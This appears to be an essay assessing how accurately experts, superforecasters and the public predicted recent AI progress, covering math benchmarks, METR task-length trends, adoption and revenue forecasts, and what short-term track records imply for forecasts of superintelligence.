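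A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance is not wrong when it happens. The surprise is how soon it came. If the chance was the same every year and added up to 60% over 15 years, it was

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

in the first year. An expert who expected AI to keep improving should have put less than that on the first year and more on the later ones. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were further out, with a median of about 2054 for a problem of this kind.

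Todd underestimated how quickly AI would master FrontierMath, and he wrongly thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. The second mistake matters more for superintelligence, because many skeptics' arguments depend on such a gap. But mathematics is unusually easy to train AI on, so an expert who underestimated progress in it may still be right about medicine or politics.

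### The length of tasks

LEAP also asked how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete by the end of 2026 with an 80% success rate, as measured by METR. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model had reached 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months left in the forecast period. In November, METR released a new version of its measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the May result is the most direct comparison with what the panelists were asked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon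 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original trend was a doubling every four months. At that rate, the best model would have passed 3.5 hours by the end of May and eight hours around the end of October. The median expert had given a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

A model that succeeds on METR's tasks may still fail at ordinary work of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks come with complete instructions and a computer can grade them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on the company's real research completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, double the 23% in March but still far below 80%. The panel therefore underestimated progress on METR's measure, but possibly underestimated progress toward AI that can do a researcher's job by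 less.

### Forecasts of how much people would use AI

Very few forecasts of adoption can be checked yet. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. People appear to have adopted AI faster than most forecasters expected.

Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP had told its panelists that AI assisted with 2% of American work hours in November 2024. A later version of the same research put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If these panelists made the forecasts that Todd cites, they expected use to double from 2% to 4%, but it grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. In that case, they overestimated growth, and their forecast of the level was too low because the starting figure was too low. The measure is also so rough that the difference between 4% and 5.7% may not mean much.

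Revenue forecasts were further off, and most were too low. AI Digest's respondents had an outdated baseline, but Epoch AI shows that this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that level by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year was too high, at about twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at last quarter's rate.

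Revenue can rise because more people use AI or because existing customers use better models far more heavily, and the published figures can't be used to separate these causes. Coding agents have probably produced a lot of the growth from heavier use, so forecasters may have misjudged what AI could do for programmers more than how fast it would reach everyone else.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, but that the transformed world others predicted has not yet arrived. Forecasters can also overestimate how fast a new technology will spread. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and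 the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

Forecasters clearly misjudged what AI could do on tests. Their forecasts of how much people would use AI can't yet be judged, because the only evidence is one uncertain measure of working time and a few revenue figures. LEAP's forecast that AI will assist with 18% of work hours by 2030 will allow a much better check.

### Older predictions and measured trends

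Skeptics often point out that people have predicted the imminent arrival of human-level AI for as long as the field has existed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made, which suggests that forecasters relied more on what sounded plausible than on knowledge. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were no different from non-experts', but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error.

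Defenders of current forecasts usually reply that forecasters in the 1960s had no data to extrapolate from, whereas today's can measure progress. The 2022 tournament partly supports this, because individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. The argument applies well to the AI Futures Project, which bases its dates on data about task lengths and research speed. It applies less well to the large surveys, because most respondents spend only a few minutes on their answers. The wait for HLMI that respondents predict has shrunk from 45 years to 18 rather than staying fixed, but 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common in past forecasts.

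Extending a measured trend far beyond the data can still mislead. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months from 3.1 hours, it would reach a working year (about 2,000 hours) after roughly nine doublings, in mid-2029. If it doubles every six months, it would take until early 2031. Measurement errors matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that METR's task lengths could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the date by only about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

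It is less clear what the trend means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Models could therefore go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks with far less improvement than they needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both steps are tenfold. Part of the early trend came from this easier step. METR also warned in May that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its task collection, so forecasts about year-long tasks go far beyond what anyone had tested.

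### From a short record to a distant date

People who did well on recent questions disagree about the long term, so their track records don't settle which long-term view to trust. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was barely correlated with how likely people thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

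A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on both how fast AI is improving and how far it has to go. Recent forecasting questions test only the speed. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to gain 10 points a year on some index and believes superintelligence is 100 points away, so she predicts it in ten years. AI then gains 15 points a year, much faster than she expected. If that pace continues, her date is too late only if superintelligence is less than 150 points away.

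| Real distance | Arrival at 15 points a year | Her ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 6.7 years | Too late |
| 150 points | 10 years | Right |
| 300 points | 20 years | Too early |

People can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI illustrates this with the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects HLMI to take decades.

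Recent tests offer some support for both slower and faster forecasts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Those results suggest that AI still has far to go. In mathematics, however, it had much less far to go than almost everyone, including Todd, had thought. AI researchers have also underestimated progress in their own field. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to TheZvi, while METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

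The record is therefore a good reason to expect next year's benchmark scores to beat the median forecast, but a weaker reason to change a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. A forecaster who underestimated the speed of progress should move her date earlier, unless she also finds that high scores mean less than she had assumed. Better forecasting tools may not solve this problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones.

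A more direct test comes in 2030, when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
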